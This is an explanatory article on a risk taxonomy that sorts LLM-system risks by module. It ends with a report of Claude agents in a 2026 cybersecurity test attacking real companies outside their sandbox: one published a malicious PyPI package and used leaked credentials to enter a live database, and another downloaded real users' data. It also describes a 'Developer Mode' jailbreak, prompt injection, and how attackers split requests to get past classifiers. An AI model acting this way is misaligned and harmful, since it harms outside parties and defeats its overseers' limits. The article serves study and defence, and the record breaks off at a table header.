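# Cui et al.'s risk taxonomy for large language model systems, sorted by system module

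## What the survey is and how it assigns a risk to a module

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most people use one through a chat website or a coding assistant, which also depends on filters, servers, databases and other programs, any of which can fail. The model and everything around it make up an LLM system. A risk taxonomy for such a system is a list of what can go wrong, sorted by some rule. In *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort risks by the part of the system where they arise.

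Sixteen researchers at Zhongguancun Laboratory, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group wrote the survey. They posted it as a preprint on 11 January 2024 and have not revised it. As of September 2024, the computer science bibliography dblp listed no journal or conference version. The survey is intended for engineers and developers who build LLM systems. It gathers more than 440 works, nearly all from before 2024, so the models it typically discusses are GPT-4, Llama 2 and Google's Bard. It lists risks, then mitigations (measures that make a risk less likely or less harmful), then benchmarks (standard tests that researchers run on models). It sorts the risks and mitigations by system module, and the benchmarks by four properties (robustness, truthfulness, ethics and bias).

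### How developers train a language model

Training runs in stages, and a fault can enter at each. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until it gets better at guessing the next token, a word or a fragment of one. Most of this text comes from the open web. In its decision on ChatGPT, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, reported OpenAI's own figure that more than 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. The rest came from licensed collections or from OpenAI itself. Nobody can read that much text, so errors, insults and private details get in.

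Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often questions paired with good answers. People can check a set of this size, but each example has more influence on the model. Cui and colleagues warn that even a little bad data at this stage can do severe damage.

Developers then usually train the model further using human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Where those scores differ from what the people want, the language model can learn to write answers that score highly but that they don't want.

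Once people start using the finished model, its parameters normally stay fixed. Its output then depends on the text it receives: the user's prompt, the operator's standing instructions, and anything a search engine or other external tool returns. A bad answer can therefore come from something the model learned in training or from something in the text it received, and may look the same either way.

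### The four modules

Cui and colleagues divide an LLM system into four modules. The input module screens each prompt before it reaches the model. The language model module consists of the trained model and its training data. The output module checks the model's response and returns it to the user. The toolchain module is somewhat separate from this sequence because it includes the software and hardware on which developers build and run the system, as well as the external tools that the model calls.

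Each module has its own risks and mitigations. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's 2024 summary, the survey covers 12 risks and 44 sub-topics. Cui and colleagues also set out 12 mitigation strategies, which they divide into 35 defence techniques.

| Module | Risks | Mitigation strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Input: receives and screens prompts | Unsafe topics raised by ordinary users ("not-suitable-for-work" prompts); adversarial prompts | Defensive prompt design; malicious prompt detection |
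| Language model: the trained model and its training data | Privacy leakage; toxicity and bias; hallucinations; model attacks | Privacy preservation; detoxifying and debiasing; hallucination mitigation; defences against model attacks |
| Toolchain: development software, hardware, external tools | Software security issues; hardware vulnerabilities; external tool issues | Defences for development software; defences for hardware; defences for external tools |
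| Output: checks and returns the answer | Harmful content; untruthful content; unhelpful uses | Detection; intervention; watermarking |
| Total | 12 risks, 44 sub-topics | 12 strategies, 35 techniques |

An adversarial prompt is written to make the model do something its operator does not want. A hallucination is content that is nonsensical, unfaithful to its source or factually wrong. Model attacks are older techniques for attacking neural networks in general, such as planting bad examples in the training data or copying a model by querying it many times. Watermarking hides a statistical pattern in a model's text so that someone can later recognise the text as machine-written.

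The table lists twelve risks in one column and twelve mitigations in the other. For the language model and toolchain modules, each mitigation addresses the risk on the same line. For the input and output modules, the numbers match only by coincidence. An input filter may catch both unsafe topics and adversarial prompts. In the output module, detection and intervention both deal with harmful and untruthful content, while watermarking bears mainly on misuse. A developer therefore cannot assume that the mitigation for a risk is the one listed beside it.

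The sorting rule also changes between modules. The language model and toolchain modules list a risk where it originates, so bias goes under the language model because it comes from the training data. The output module lists most of its risks where somebody would notice them. Untruthful content is largely hallucination as it appears in the output, and Cui and colleagues refer the reader to the language model module for its causes. "Unhelpful uses" covers cheating at school, copyright violation and writing malicious code, where much of the harm depends on what a person does with the answer. There is a practical case for this arrangement, since the output module is the last place where a safeguard (a filter or classifier that screens prompts or answers) can stop a bad answer. But it means that the same failure may be listed under two modules.

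### Privacy leakage as the worked example

Most earlier taxonomies, Cui and colleagues argue, classify risks by what appears in the output, with separate entries for toxic text, false text and leaked personal data. Developers can't tell from these entries which part of the system to repair, and one kind of bad output can have several causes. The paper therefore sorts risks by module.

Their example is privacy leakage. Suppose that a chatbot has shown a user somebody else's email address. The taxonomy offers three places to look.

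The input module is a suspected source of the risk if the user's prompt got the model to reveal the email address. In one adversarial prompt from the survey, the user tells ChatGPT that it is running in a "Developer Mode", asks for a named person's contact details, and adds that it may guess an email address if it is not sure. To mitigate this risk, an operator can add standing instructions that warn the model about such attempts, or keep users' text clearly separate from the operator's instructions. The operator can also check each prompt with a keyword list or a trained classifier and refuse the suspicious ones.

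The address may instead have come from the training data, because models can reproduce strings from that data and link a name to details that appeared near it. In that case, the fix belongs in the language model module. Developers can use fixed rules or a classifier to remove names, addresses and phone numbers from the data before training. They can also train with differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness so that the finished model is nearly the same whether or not any one record was in the data. This protects individual records but somewhat reduces the model's performance.

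The fault can also lie in the toolchain. A dishonest provider of an external tool can hide instructions in the tool's output, and the model may follow them and reveal private details from its training data or users' prompts. Badly made plug-ins in the software developers use to test and release code can expose the training data without involving a chatbot. The remedies are ordinary computer security measures: repairing vulnerable software, using trusted tools, checking their output, and giving each program only the access it needs.

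The survey also lists privacy leakage under the output module, as a kind of harmful content, but its examples fit poorly there. Cui and colleagues cite complaints to Canada's privacy commissioner about how OpenAI collects, uses and discloses personal information, and employees who disclose business secrets by using LLM systems at work. The employees disclose the secrets in their inputs, and the complaints concern how a company handles data at every stage, so filtering the model's answers would do little about either.

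OpenAI's replies to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali show a developer working in several modules at once. The company said that it left out websites holding large volumes of personal data, removed personal information during fine-tuning, and taught its models to refuse requests for private details about people who are not public figures. It also said that it could not exclude all personal information from training, because the model needs some of it to learn how language works. OpenAI's handling of false statements about people fits awkwardly into a taxonomy that sorts risks by origin, because the fault is in the model but the repair is sometimes made at the output. The company corrects the model where it can, for instance by further fine-tuning, and where that fails, it keeps the person's information out of the answers entirely.

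### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

The argument can be tested on a real leak. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI explained the cause in a post, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, which Cui et al. cite.

OpenAI kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, so that it didn't have to query its main database for every request. The cache ran on the open-source software Redis, and OpenAI's server connected to it through a library called redis-py, which kept a pool of connections and reused them. Each request and its reply used the same connection. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually the leftover reply was the wrong type of data and the user got an error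 message. Occasionally the type matched, and the server accepted another customer's data as a valid answer.

The bug was already in the library. OpenAI triggered it at 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday with a change to its own server that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

OpenAI later found that the bug, which had exposed conversation titles, might also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active during a nine-hour window. Those details included name, email address, payment address, and the type, last four digits and expiry date of a credit card, but never a full card number. A stranger could see them only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or visiting the subscription page at the wrong moment, and OpenAI believed that very few people's data had actually been revealed to anyone else. The post gives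 no worldwide count. OpenAI told Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali that it had emailed everyone possibly affected, including 440 people in Italy, and South Korea's privacy commission counted 687 Korean users, according to Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*.

On a list sorted by output, this incident counts as privacy leakage, as does the email address coaxed out of the model. But nobody had written an adversarial prompt here, and the payment details came from a cache, not from the model's memory of its training data. Cleaning that data or using differential privacy would not have prevented the leak. Neither would a filter on the model's answers, since a billing page does not pass through one. The case therefore supports Cui and colleagues' main point, because a developer who went by the symptom alone would have looked for the fault in the wrong part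 of the system.

The fault is in a library that connects a web server to its cache. It plainly belongs in the toolchain module, but it fits none of the survey's four groups of software tools: programming-language runtimes, pipelines for testing and releasing code, deep learning frameworks, and tools that prepare data. The main defence the survey offers, control-flow integrity, blocks attackers who try to divert a program from its permitted paths, but this fault involved no attacker. NIST's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), the entry for the bug in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, classes it as an off-by-one error, a slip in counting that pairs each request with the reply to a neighbouring request. The entry also refers to a second record for data leaking across such connections in general, because the first round of fixes changed only one type of operation.

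OpenAI sent the Redis maintainers a patch and added its own check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. The check guards against similar bugs in any library. Attributing the fault to the "toolchain" is correct but coarse, because the term covers both the library's bug and the server change that triggered it.

The bug was in other people's code, but OpenAI had a duty to report the leak, and the South Korean commission fined it 3.6 million won for failing in that duty, Asia Business Daily reported. In Italy, an inquiry that began with news of the bug expanded to cover the legal basis for training on personal data, the privacy notice and age checks, and ended in a 15 million euro fine. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled that decision on jurisdictional grounds because Ireland's regulator had become the competent authority in February 2024, while the Italian case was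 still open.

### A claim without a test

Cui and colleagues write that the taxonomy lets developers "quickly identify modules related to a specific issue" and choose a suitable mitigation. They report no test of this, such as giving engineers a set of past failures and measuring whether those with the module list found the faulty part more often or sooner than those with an output-sorted list. In the privacy example, the list usefully identifies three possible sources but includes no procedure for choosing among them. OpenAI found the source by examining how its connections behaved and going through its logs.

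The categories also rest on the judgment of Cui and colleagues. They do not describe how they searched for the literature or what they left out, and they do not report checking whether two people would assign the same incident to the same module. Two careful readers could easily disagree, because hallucination is under one module and untruthful content is under another. The 44 sub-topics are best taken as the problems that sixteen researchers had collected by the start of 2024. None of the sub-topics fits the ChatGPT leak, even though the paper cites it.

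## Risks and remedies in the input, language model and output modules

In ordinary use a text passes through the input, language model and output modules, in that order.

### Prompts and the filters that screen them

Cui and colleagues sort risky prompts by what the user is trying to do. An unsafe prompt raises a dangerous or offensive subject, such as a crime or an insult to some group, though the user may mean no harm. In an adversarial prompt, the user deliberately tries to bypass the operator's rules. A filter works only from the wording, so it can easily confuse the two. Unsafe prompts are also harder to spot when the user implies an objectionable opinion instead of stating it.

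Adversarial prompts include prompt injection and jailbreaks. In prompt injection, an attacker inserts text that the model treats as an instruction. This text may replace the operator's task with the attacker's own (goal hijacking) or make the model print the operator's confidential instructions (prompt leaking). Prompt leaking proved considerably harder in experiments. The inserted text can also reach the model through a web page or an external tool. In a jailbreak, the attacker builds a scenario to get an answer that the model's usage policy forbids. Some jailbreaks need only one message, which may set up a role-play or disguise the request. Others lead up to the request over several turns, or use a second model to write the prompt.

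One remedy, defensive prompt design, changes what surrounds the user's text. The operator can add a warning about manipulation, or repeat its own instructions after the user's text so that an attacker's text doesn't come last. It can also enclose the user's text in random characters or a fixed data format, which helps the model tell that text from an instruction. These measures take very little effort to add, but they only work if the model follows the operator's instructions, which the attacker is trying to prevent.

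The other remedy is to detect malicious prompts and refuse them. Checking prompts against a keyword list is fast, but it can miss requests phrased in words that aren't on the list. A trained classifier can recognise such requests, though Cui and colleagues warn that a fixed set of classifiers will miss new kinds of attack.

In automated tests that Anthropic describes in *Constitutional Classifiers*, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against its Claude model without classifiers, compared with 4.4% when one classifier checked prompts and another checked answers. This system required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to a later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

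Attackers found two ways around separate prompt and answer classifiers. They could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, so the prompt classifier had no complete request to detect. They could also have the model answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the prompt, which the answer classifier did not receive. The disguises also reduced the model's performance. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another.

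Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks each answer together with its prompt while the model is writing the answer. Testers whom Anthropic asked to attack the systems found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair. The new rate is about half the old one, but the old rate would have produced only about four weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could be due to chance.

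The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run than the older pair. To reduce this, the team first screened exchanges with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the language model already computes as it writes. The probe takes very little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger check. The final system used a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those were presumably harmful, so the share of harmless requests it would refuse is even lower. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a single method that drew out answers to all eight forbidden test questions in the detail an unguarded model would give.

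Prompt-level defences tend to fail once attackers learn how they work, and experts with automated tools broke an intermediate version of this system.

### Private data in the model

A language model can reveal personal details in two ways, which Cui and colleagues illustrate with an invented person called Alice. One is by memorising its training data. If that data contains the greeting "Have a good day!" followed by alice@email.com, a model that has memorised the string may complete it for anyone who types the greeting, even someone who has never heard of Alice. Memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times the string occurs in the data, and the length of the matching prompt.

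A model can also leak personal information by associating it with a person's name. If "Alice" and her email address often appeared close together in the training data, the model may supply the address when a user writes "The email address of Alice is". Cui and colleagues consider association more dangerous than memorization because an attacker needs to know only something about the victim, not the exact text that preceded the address.

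Removing duplicate documents reduces memorisation. Removing the address deals with both routes, but only if the developer's software recognises it as private. Differential privacy doesn't depend on recognising private data, because it limits the influence of every record. It is defined by comparing two training sets that are identical except that one includes Alice's record. Training is differentially private if, for any group of possible finished models, the probability of getting a model in that group from either set is at most e^ε times the probability from the other. A larger ε (epsilon) means a weaker privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.1, Alice's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1.

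Developers achieve this by limiting how much any one example can change the model's parameters and adding random noise to each update. The noise obscures useful facts as well as private ones, so the model gets worse, and a smaller ε requires more noise. The guarantee also weakens when data is repeated. If Alice's address appears in 50 records, the factor for all of them can rise to e^5, or about 148, which gives her very little protection. Differential privacy therefore works best when developers remove duplicates first.

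Toxic and biased training data presents a similar trade-off. A classifier marked about 0.2% of the documents in Llama 2's pre-training data as toxic. Filtering out such documents can make the model worse at language in general and accidentally remove text about particular demographic groups. OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-4, but the developers of Llama 2 chose not to.

### Five sources of hallucination

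Cui and colleagues list five sources of hallucination and five kinds of remedy. They do not match remedies to sources, but their descriptions suggest the following matches.

| Source | What goes wrong | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gaps | The fact is too rare or too recent for the model to have learned it | Supply search results or database entries with the question |
| Noisy training data | The model learned something false | Clean the data; give factual sources more weight |
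| False recall | The model learned the fact but produces a different one, perhaps about someone with a similar name | Adjust the choice of tokens, for instance by comparing predictions from the model's earlier and later layers |
| Pursuit of consistency | The model repeats a mistake made by the user or in its own earlier text | Fine-tune on examples where the user's opinion is no guide to the truth |
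| Defective decoding | A random choice among likely tokens starts an error, and later tokens build on it | Reduce the randomness as the sentence goes on |

Two of the survey's remedies don't fit in a single row. Human feedback can reward accurate answers whatever the source of the error, and several models can debate an answer until they agree, though this takes a lot of computation. Remedies can also work against each other. Supplying search results helps with a knowledge gap only if the model relies on them, and some decoding methods increase that reliance. But a model that relies more on supplied text is also more likely to copy mistakes in it, which is the fault in the fourth row.

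Cui et al. expected hallucination about conceptual knowledge to get worse as models grew, but results from late 2026 are much more mixed. They come from a test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, in which a model answers difficult factual questions without search or any other tool. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it declined.

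In October 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's next models did no better, with 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

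These rates apply only to the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of its answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the remaining 42% and comes to about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Opus 5.5 an overall score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together with its 50% rate, this implies about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude therefore answered more questions correctly than Gemini but also gave over three times as many wrong answers.

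Knowledge gaps explain why a model lacks the right answer, but not why it answers anyway. Jackson and colleagues add a cause that is not among the survey's five. They cite a 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, who argue that most benchmarks give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance, so developers who train for high scores teach their models to guess. The resulting fault is in the model, but it comes from the tests, which Cui and colleagues treat as a way to measure risk and do not list among its sources.

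### Attacks on the model itself

Cui and colleagues also consider five older kinds of model attack and judge whether each works on a large language model. They rate three as feasible:

- Inference attacks reveal what the training data contained. Researchers have extracted training text from GPT-2 in this way.
- Evasion attacks use small changes to an input to cause a wrong answer.
- Overhead attacks use inputs that consume as much computation as possible, so that the service slows down or stops.

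Cui et al. rate extraction and poisoning attacks as "scenario dependent". In an extraction attack, someone queries a model many times and trains a copy on its answers. Copying all of a large model's abilities this way is hard, but copying its skill in one field may be practical. In a poisoning attack, the attacker must get bad examples into the training data. Researchers have used poisoning to plant hidden triggers in GPT-Neo, an open model.

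The ratings cover only whether an attack can work, not what it would cost or how often anyone tries it, and much of the evidence is from models that were already old in 2024. Most of the defences also come from earlier work. Differential privacy limits inference attacks, and a cap on computation per request limits overhead attacks. Operators can add noise to a model's answers to make the model harder to copy, but this makes the answers worse for everyone, and attackers have learned to detect the noise and correct for it.

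### The last check before the user

In the output module, which deals with finished text, harmful content means biased, toxic or private material. Untruthful content includes answers that contradict a document the user supplied and false statements about the world, such as the claim in the first demonstration of Google's Bard that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. "Unhelpful uses" covers deliberate misuse and careless reliance on the model's code or its legal and medical advice.

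The output module detects harmful content with word lists or classifiers, much as the input module does. To detect falsehood, a system can compare the answer with a reliable source, or ask the model the same question several times and treat inconsistent answers as a sign of guessing. The second method needs no outside source, but it misses any error that the model makes consistently.

Once a detector has found a problem, the system can withhold the answer or correct it. Withholding it is simple but can block useful text. In Cui and colleagues' example, a filter that reacts to sexual vocabulary would block legitimate answers from a medical service. To correct a false answer, the system can look up supporting facts and have the model revise its text, which takes more time and computation.

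In the best-known method of watermarking, the system uses the preceding tokens to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The division changes at every step. The model then favours green tokens, but too slightly for a reader to notice. Someone who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 100 green ones, and a count of at least 140 would occur by chance less than once in ten million texts. In a 20-token text, the same proportion, at least 14 green, would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the method needs a fairly long passage. Paraphrasing can remove the watermark, and favouring green tokens can make the model somewhat worse at its task. A watermark also does not indicate whether a text is true or harmful.

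### How well the sorting holds up

Cui et al. list bias, toxicity, privacy leakage and falsehood under both the language model and the output module. The output module's only other category is "unhelpful uses", which includes plagiarism, cyberattacks and copyright violation. Plagiarism and cyberattacks are things people do with an answer, which may itself have no faults. Copyright violation is less clear, because a model can reproduce a protected work for a user who doesn't recognise it, but then the problem again comes from the language model, which memorised the work. The output module also has faults of its own, such as a filter that blocks medical answers, but Cui et al. mention this only as a caution about remedies.

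The input module has a similar problem. Its risks come from what users type, but one of them, adversarial prompts, also appears elsewhere in the taxonomy as some of the survey's evidence for evasion attacks on GPT-4.

The survey's worked example also departs from the scheme. It doesn't list the output module among the places to look for a privacy leak, although Cui and colleagues recommend software in that module to check answers for sensitive information. A developer who followed the example would omit this check, which might still stop Alice's address from reaching a stranger.

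The double entries make sense because one risk may need repair in two places. Cui and colleagues describe the output risks as content "mistakenly passed by the output module", so an entry there can mean that the module failed to stop something that went wrong earlier. Developers build safeguards this way. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) presents IBM's safeguard models, which check both prompts and answers for social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour and violence. They check only prompts for jailbreaks, and only answers for claims that the supplied documents do not support.

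This defence works better for the remedies than for the risks. The survey lists "toxicity" under both the model and the output. A developer needs to know that these are one fault with two possible repairs, but the survey gives an explicit cross-reference only for falsehood. Newer safeguards also span modules. Anthropic's final system checks the prompt, the model's internal numbers and the answer together, because checking the prompt and the answer separately had left gaps for attackers.

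### The benchmarks

Of the 24 benchmarks in Cui and colleagues' table, 21 cover only one of the four properties (robustness, truthfulness, ethics and bias). TruthfulQA, for example, consists of questions with known correct and incorrect answers. PromptBench tests whether spelling errors and synonyms worsen a model's answers. Some others are collections of labelled text for testing hate speech or hallucination detectors. All 24 work on text, and none runs a complete system with its filters and tools. A good score on TruthfulQA therefore doesn't show whether an output filter works. Anthropic's comparison of Claude with and without classifiers does measure how much a safeguard contributes, because the model stays the same.

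Public benchmarks also become less reliable over time, since developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks and found that each carried a significant risk of misleading people who use it to decide whether a model is fit for a purpose. The researchers' scores for the benchmarks depend on judgment, and when five of them scored the same benchmark separately, they agreed only moderately.

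Testers have since moved towards private questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 60% of its main index on tests with private questions or withheld answers, and has removed from AA-Omniscience the questions that were public or that models had largely mastered. Much of the safety testing now appears in the reports that developers publish with each model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the model's capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and on the safeguards around it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the card's material on safety training, resistance to jailbreaks and real-time safeguards under separate headings. This division is much closer to the survey's modules than the survey's own benchmarks are.

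## Risks and remedies in the toolchain module

The toolchain module covers development software, hardware and external tools, and the other three modules all depend on it. Cui and colleagues note that earlier surveys rarely discussed toolchain security.

A count of the literature mostly supports them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations*, sorted 238 papers by the components they studied. Only 8 papers (2.6%) concerned the toolchain and 11 (3.6%) concerned platforms such as hardware and code-sharing sites, compared with 66 (21.8%) for applications and 218 (71.9%) for data, models, prompts and code. The percentages are shares of the combined count of 303, which exceeds 238 presumably because some papers cover several components. The toolchain share would be higher under the survey's broader definition, which includes hardware and software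 libraries, but toolchain and platforms together still make up only 19 of the 303.

### Software for building and running models

Cui and colleagues cover four groups of development software: language runtimes, testing and release pipelines, deep learning frameworks, and data preparation tools. Some runtimes, which execute the developers' code, have flaws that let a badly written script use up a machine's memory. An attacker can exploit data preparation tools, for instance with an image that shows something different when the software shrinks it.

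One of the survey's examples, CVE-2023-25674, is a bug in TensorFlow, a framework that performs the calculations for training models. Programs find data in memory by its address, and one TensorFlow operation could try to use a null address, which points to nothing. This crashes the program and any training run that depends on it.

The survey's main defence against attackers who try to divert a program is control-flow integrity. A tool works out in advance which jumps between pieces of code are legitimate, and the program checks its jumps against those rules as it runs. These checks add a lot of overhead in software as large as an LLM system, though looser rules and special hardware reduce it. The checks would not prevent the TensorFlow crash, which involves no forbidden jump.

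A provenance graph helps investigators after an attack and can help detect one in progress. The operating system logs which program used which file, network connection or device, and analysis software joins the records into a graph. Investigators can trace it backwards, say from a stolen file to the plug-in that read it. But detailed logging slows the system, and the intermediate numbers a model produces take up a lot of storage. The log may also contain private data, which gives attackers another target. Even a complete log of this kind would not explain why the model wrote a particular sentence.

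In *SoK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied flaws that people have found in this kind of software. They searched GitHub for popular LLM projects and collected vulnerability reports from public databases, security firms and huntr, a site that pays people for finding bugs. Two researchers labelled samples of the reports separately, and a third settled disagreements. The final set had 529 vulnerabilities in 75 projects, reported between January 2023 and October 2024.

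| Root cause | Vulnerabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor control of files, memory and other resources | 242 (45.7%) | A request for one file opens a different one |
| Failure to make text safe before using it | 133 (25.1%) | The system runs harmful code that a model wrote |
| Poor access control | 65 (12.3%) | Someone removed from an organisation can still edit its prompts |
| Errors in calculation or in handling exceptions | 14 (2.6%) | An unchecked negative number corrupts memory |
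| Other | 75 (14.2%) | |

The most common flaw was path traversal, with 130 cases. An attacker adds "../", which means "go up one folder", to a file name to reach files outside the folder the program was supposed to use. Control-flow integrity doesn't prevent this, because the program makes only legitimate jumps while opening the wrong file. Cui and colleagues recommend control-flow integrity because, in their view, most vulnerabilities in development software are used to divert a program's control flow. That may be true of the runtimes and frameworks they had in mind, but it isn't true of this sample.

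The sample also fits the survey's four groups poorly. User interfaces and applications, which belong to none of the groups, had 210 of the vulnerabilities (39.7%). Software for logging and managing models had another 124 (23.4%), and training frameworks, which do match a group, had 67 (12.7%). These shares depend partly on where people look for bugs. About two thirds of the reports the researchers labelled came from huntr, and four projects account for a third of the final 529 vulnerabilities.

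Only 300 of the vulnerabilities (56.7%) had a fix. Of those fixes, 24 were ineffective and led to 34 further vulnerabilities. For example, MLflow, a program for tracking experiments, checked file paths for attempts to leave the permitted folder, but attackers could get past the check by encoding the dots in the path. After a patch, the software still decoded some text twice, so a more elaborate encoding got through. A developer who correctly traces a fault to the toolchain and installs the patch may therefore still have the fault.

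### Hardware and flipped bits

GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for language models, can leak information through side channels, which are traces of a computation such as its timing. Researchers have used these traces to extract a trained model's parameters, and others have designed protected environments that hide the computation. Training also depends on a network through which many servers continually exchange model updates. Short bursts of hostile traffic can disrupt that exchange, but operators can install detectors that learn to recognise such traffic.

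The evidence on memory faults has changed most since the survey. Memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells. In a rowhammer attack, a program reads one row so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. Cui and colleagues warned that such an attack could alter a model's parameters, but at the time nobody had demonstrated one on a separate graphics card.

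In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU. A single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. The damage is so large because the models stored numbers in a 16-bit format that uses five bits for an exponent. Flipping the highest of those five bits from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^16, so a parameter of 0.5 becomes 32,768 and the calculations that use it become useless. All five models were much smaller than a modern language model, and the attacker needed to share a GPU with the victim.

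The researchers had also switched off error correction, the defence that NVIDIA recommends and the most common one in the survey. Error correction stores extra bits alongside the data so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. Three flips can cause the hardware to accept false data. This protection was enough as long as attacks produced only a few scattered flips.

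Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to hammer the target rows much harder. With error correction off, they produced between about 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack. With error correction on, they could crash an A6000 about once an hour. They also took full control of the computer that housed it. In one version of the attack, the GPU detected a double error but kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough to use the corrupted data. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

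These attacks did not work on the newer workstation memory that was tested, or on high-bandwidth memory, which data-centre GPUs such as NVIDIA's H100 use. Most large language models run on such GPUs, so the immediate danger is mainly to people running models on older workstation cards. Error correction already takes 6.25% of the memory on these cards and can slow them by up to 10%, and stronger versions would add more overhead.

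### False information and hostile instructions from external tools

An external tool can return false statements or hidden instructions, and the damage depends on what the rest of the system does with the model's answer. Wang and colleagues found 4 vulnerabilities in plug-ins and external tools, but 28 that arose because a program trusted a model's output.

One vulnerability was in llama_index, a library that connects language models to data. To answer questions about a table, the library had the model write Python code and then ran that code. Anyone who could influence the prompt could get the model to write harmful code, which the server would run. The developers' patch rejected code containing certain patterns, such as underscores in names, but attackers could get around it by writing code without underscores.

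The failed patch illustrates the checks that Cui and colleagues recommend for anything that comes from a tool. They also recommend isolation, which means running the code in a closed environment, and least privilege, which means limiting each program's access. Neither depends on recognising an attack. Harmful code may still run, but it can't reach the company's other files or passwords. The simplest remedy is to use only trusted tools, but this limits what the system can do.

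### How a model under test attacked real companies

Isolation failed in a series of tests that Anthropic ran on its Claude models in 2026. The models were working as agents, using tools to carry out a task in many steps. The task was an exercise in breaking into a fictional company's computer to find a hidden piece of text. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environment. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misconfiguration.

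According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model found a document indicating that a user at the fictional company would install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. It needed an email address to register an account and took more than a thousand actions trying to get one.

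PyPI removed the package less than an hour after it was published, but by then it had run on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that automatically install new packages to check them. One company's scanner exposed its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. For that company this was an ordinary supply-chain attack. Under the survey's advice on least privilege, a program built to run suspicious code should not have login details for a live database.

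In three other incidents, Claude models attacked real systems after failing to reach the fictional target or find the hidden text there. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the target, recognised it as real, and downloaded its users' data anyway.

### Which module failed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a model failure. The models had been told that there was no internet, so they had some reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic revised this assessment within six weeks. In September it still called the misconfiguration the "proximate cause", but added that the misconfiguration had exposed misaligned behaviour in the models.

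Most of the new evidence came from replays, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the original record, changed what it had in front of it, and observed what it did. They also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result without the preceding text. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of them that way during the incident. In some replays, just before the model committed to its plan, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. This raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. An explicit statement that the server was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by the original route.

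Sorted by the survey's modules, the faults and the evidence about them look like this:

| Module | What went wrong | What happened, or would have happened, with a correction |
|---|---|---|
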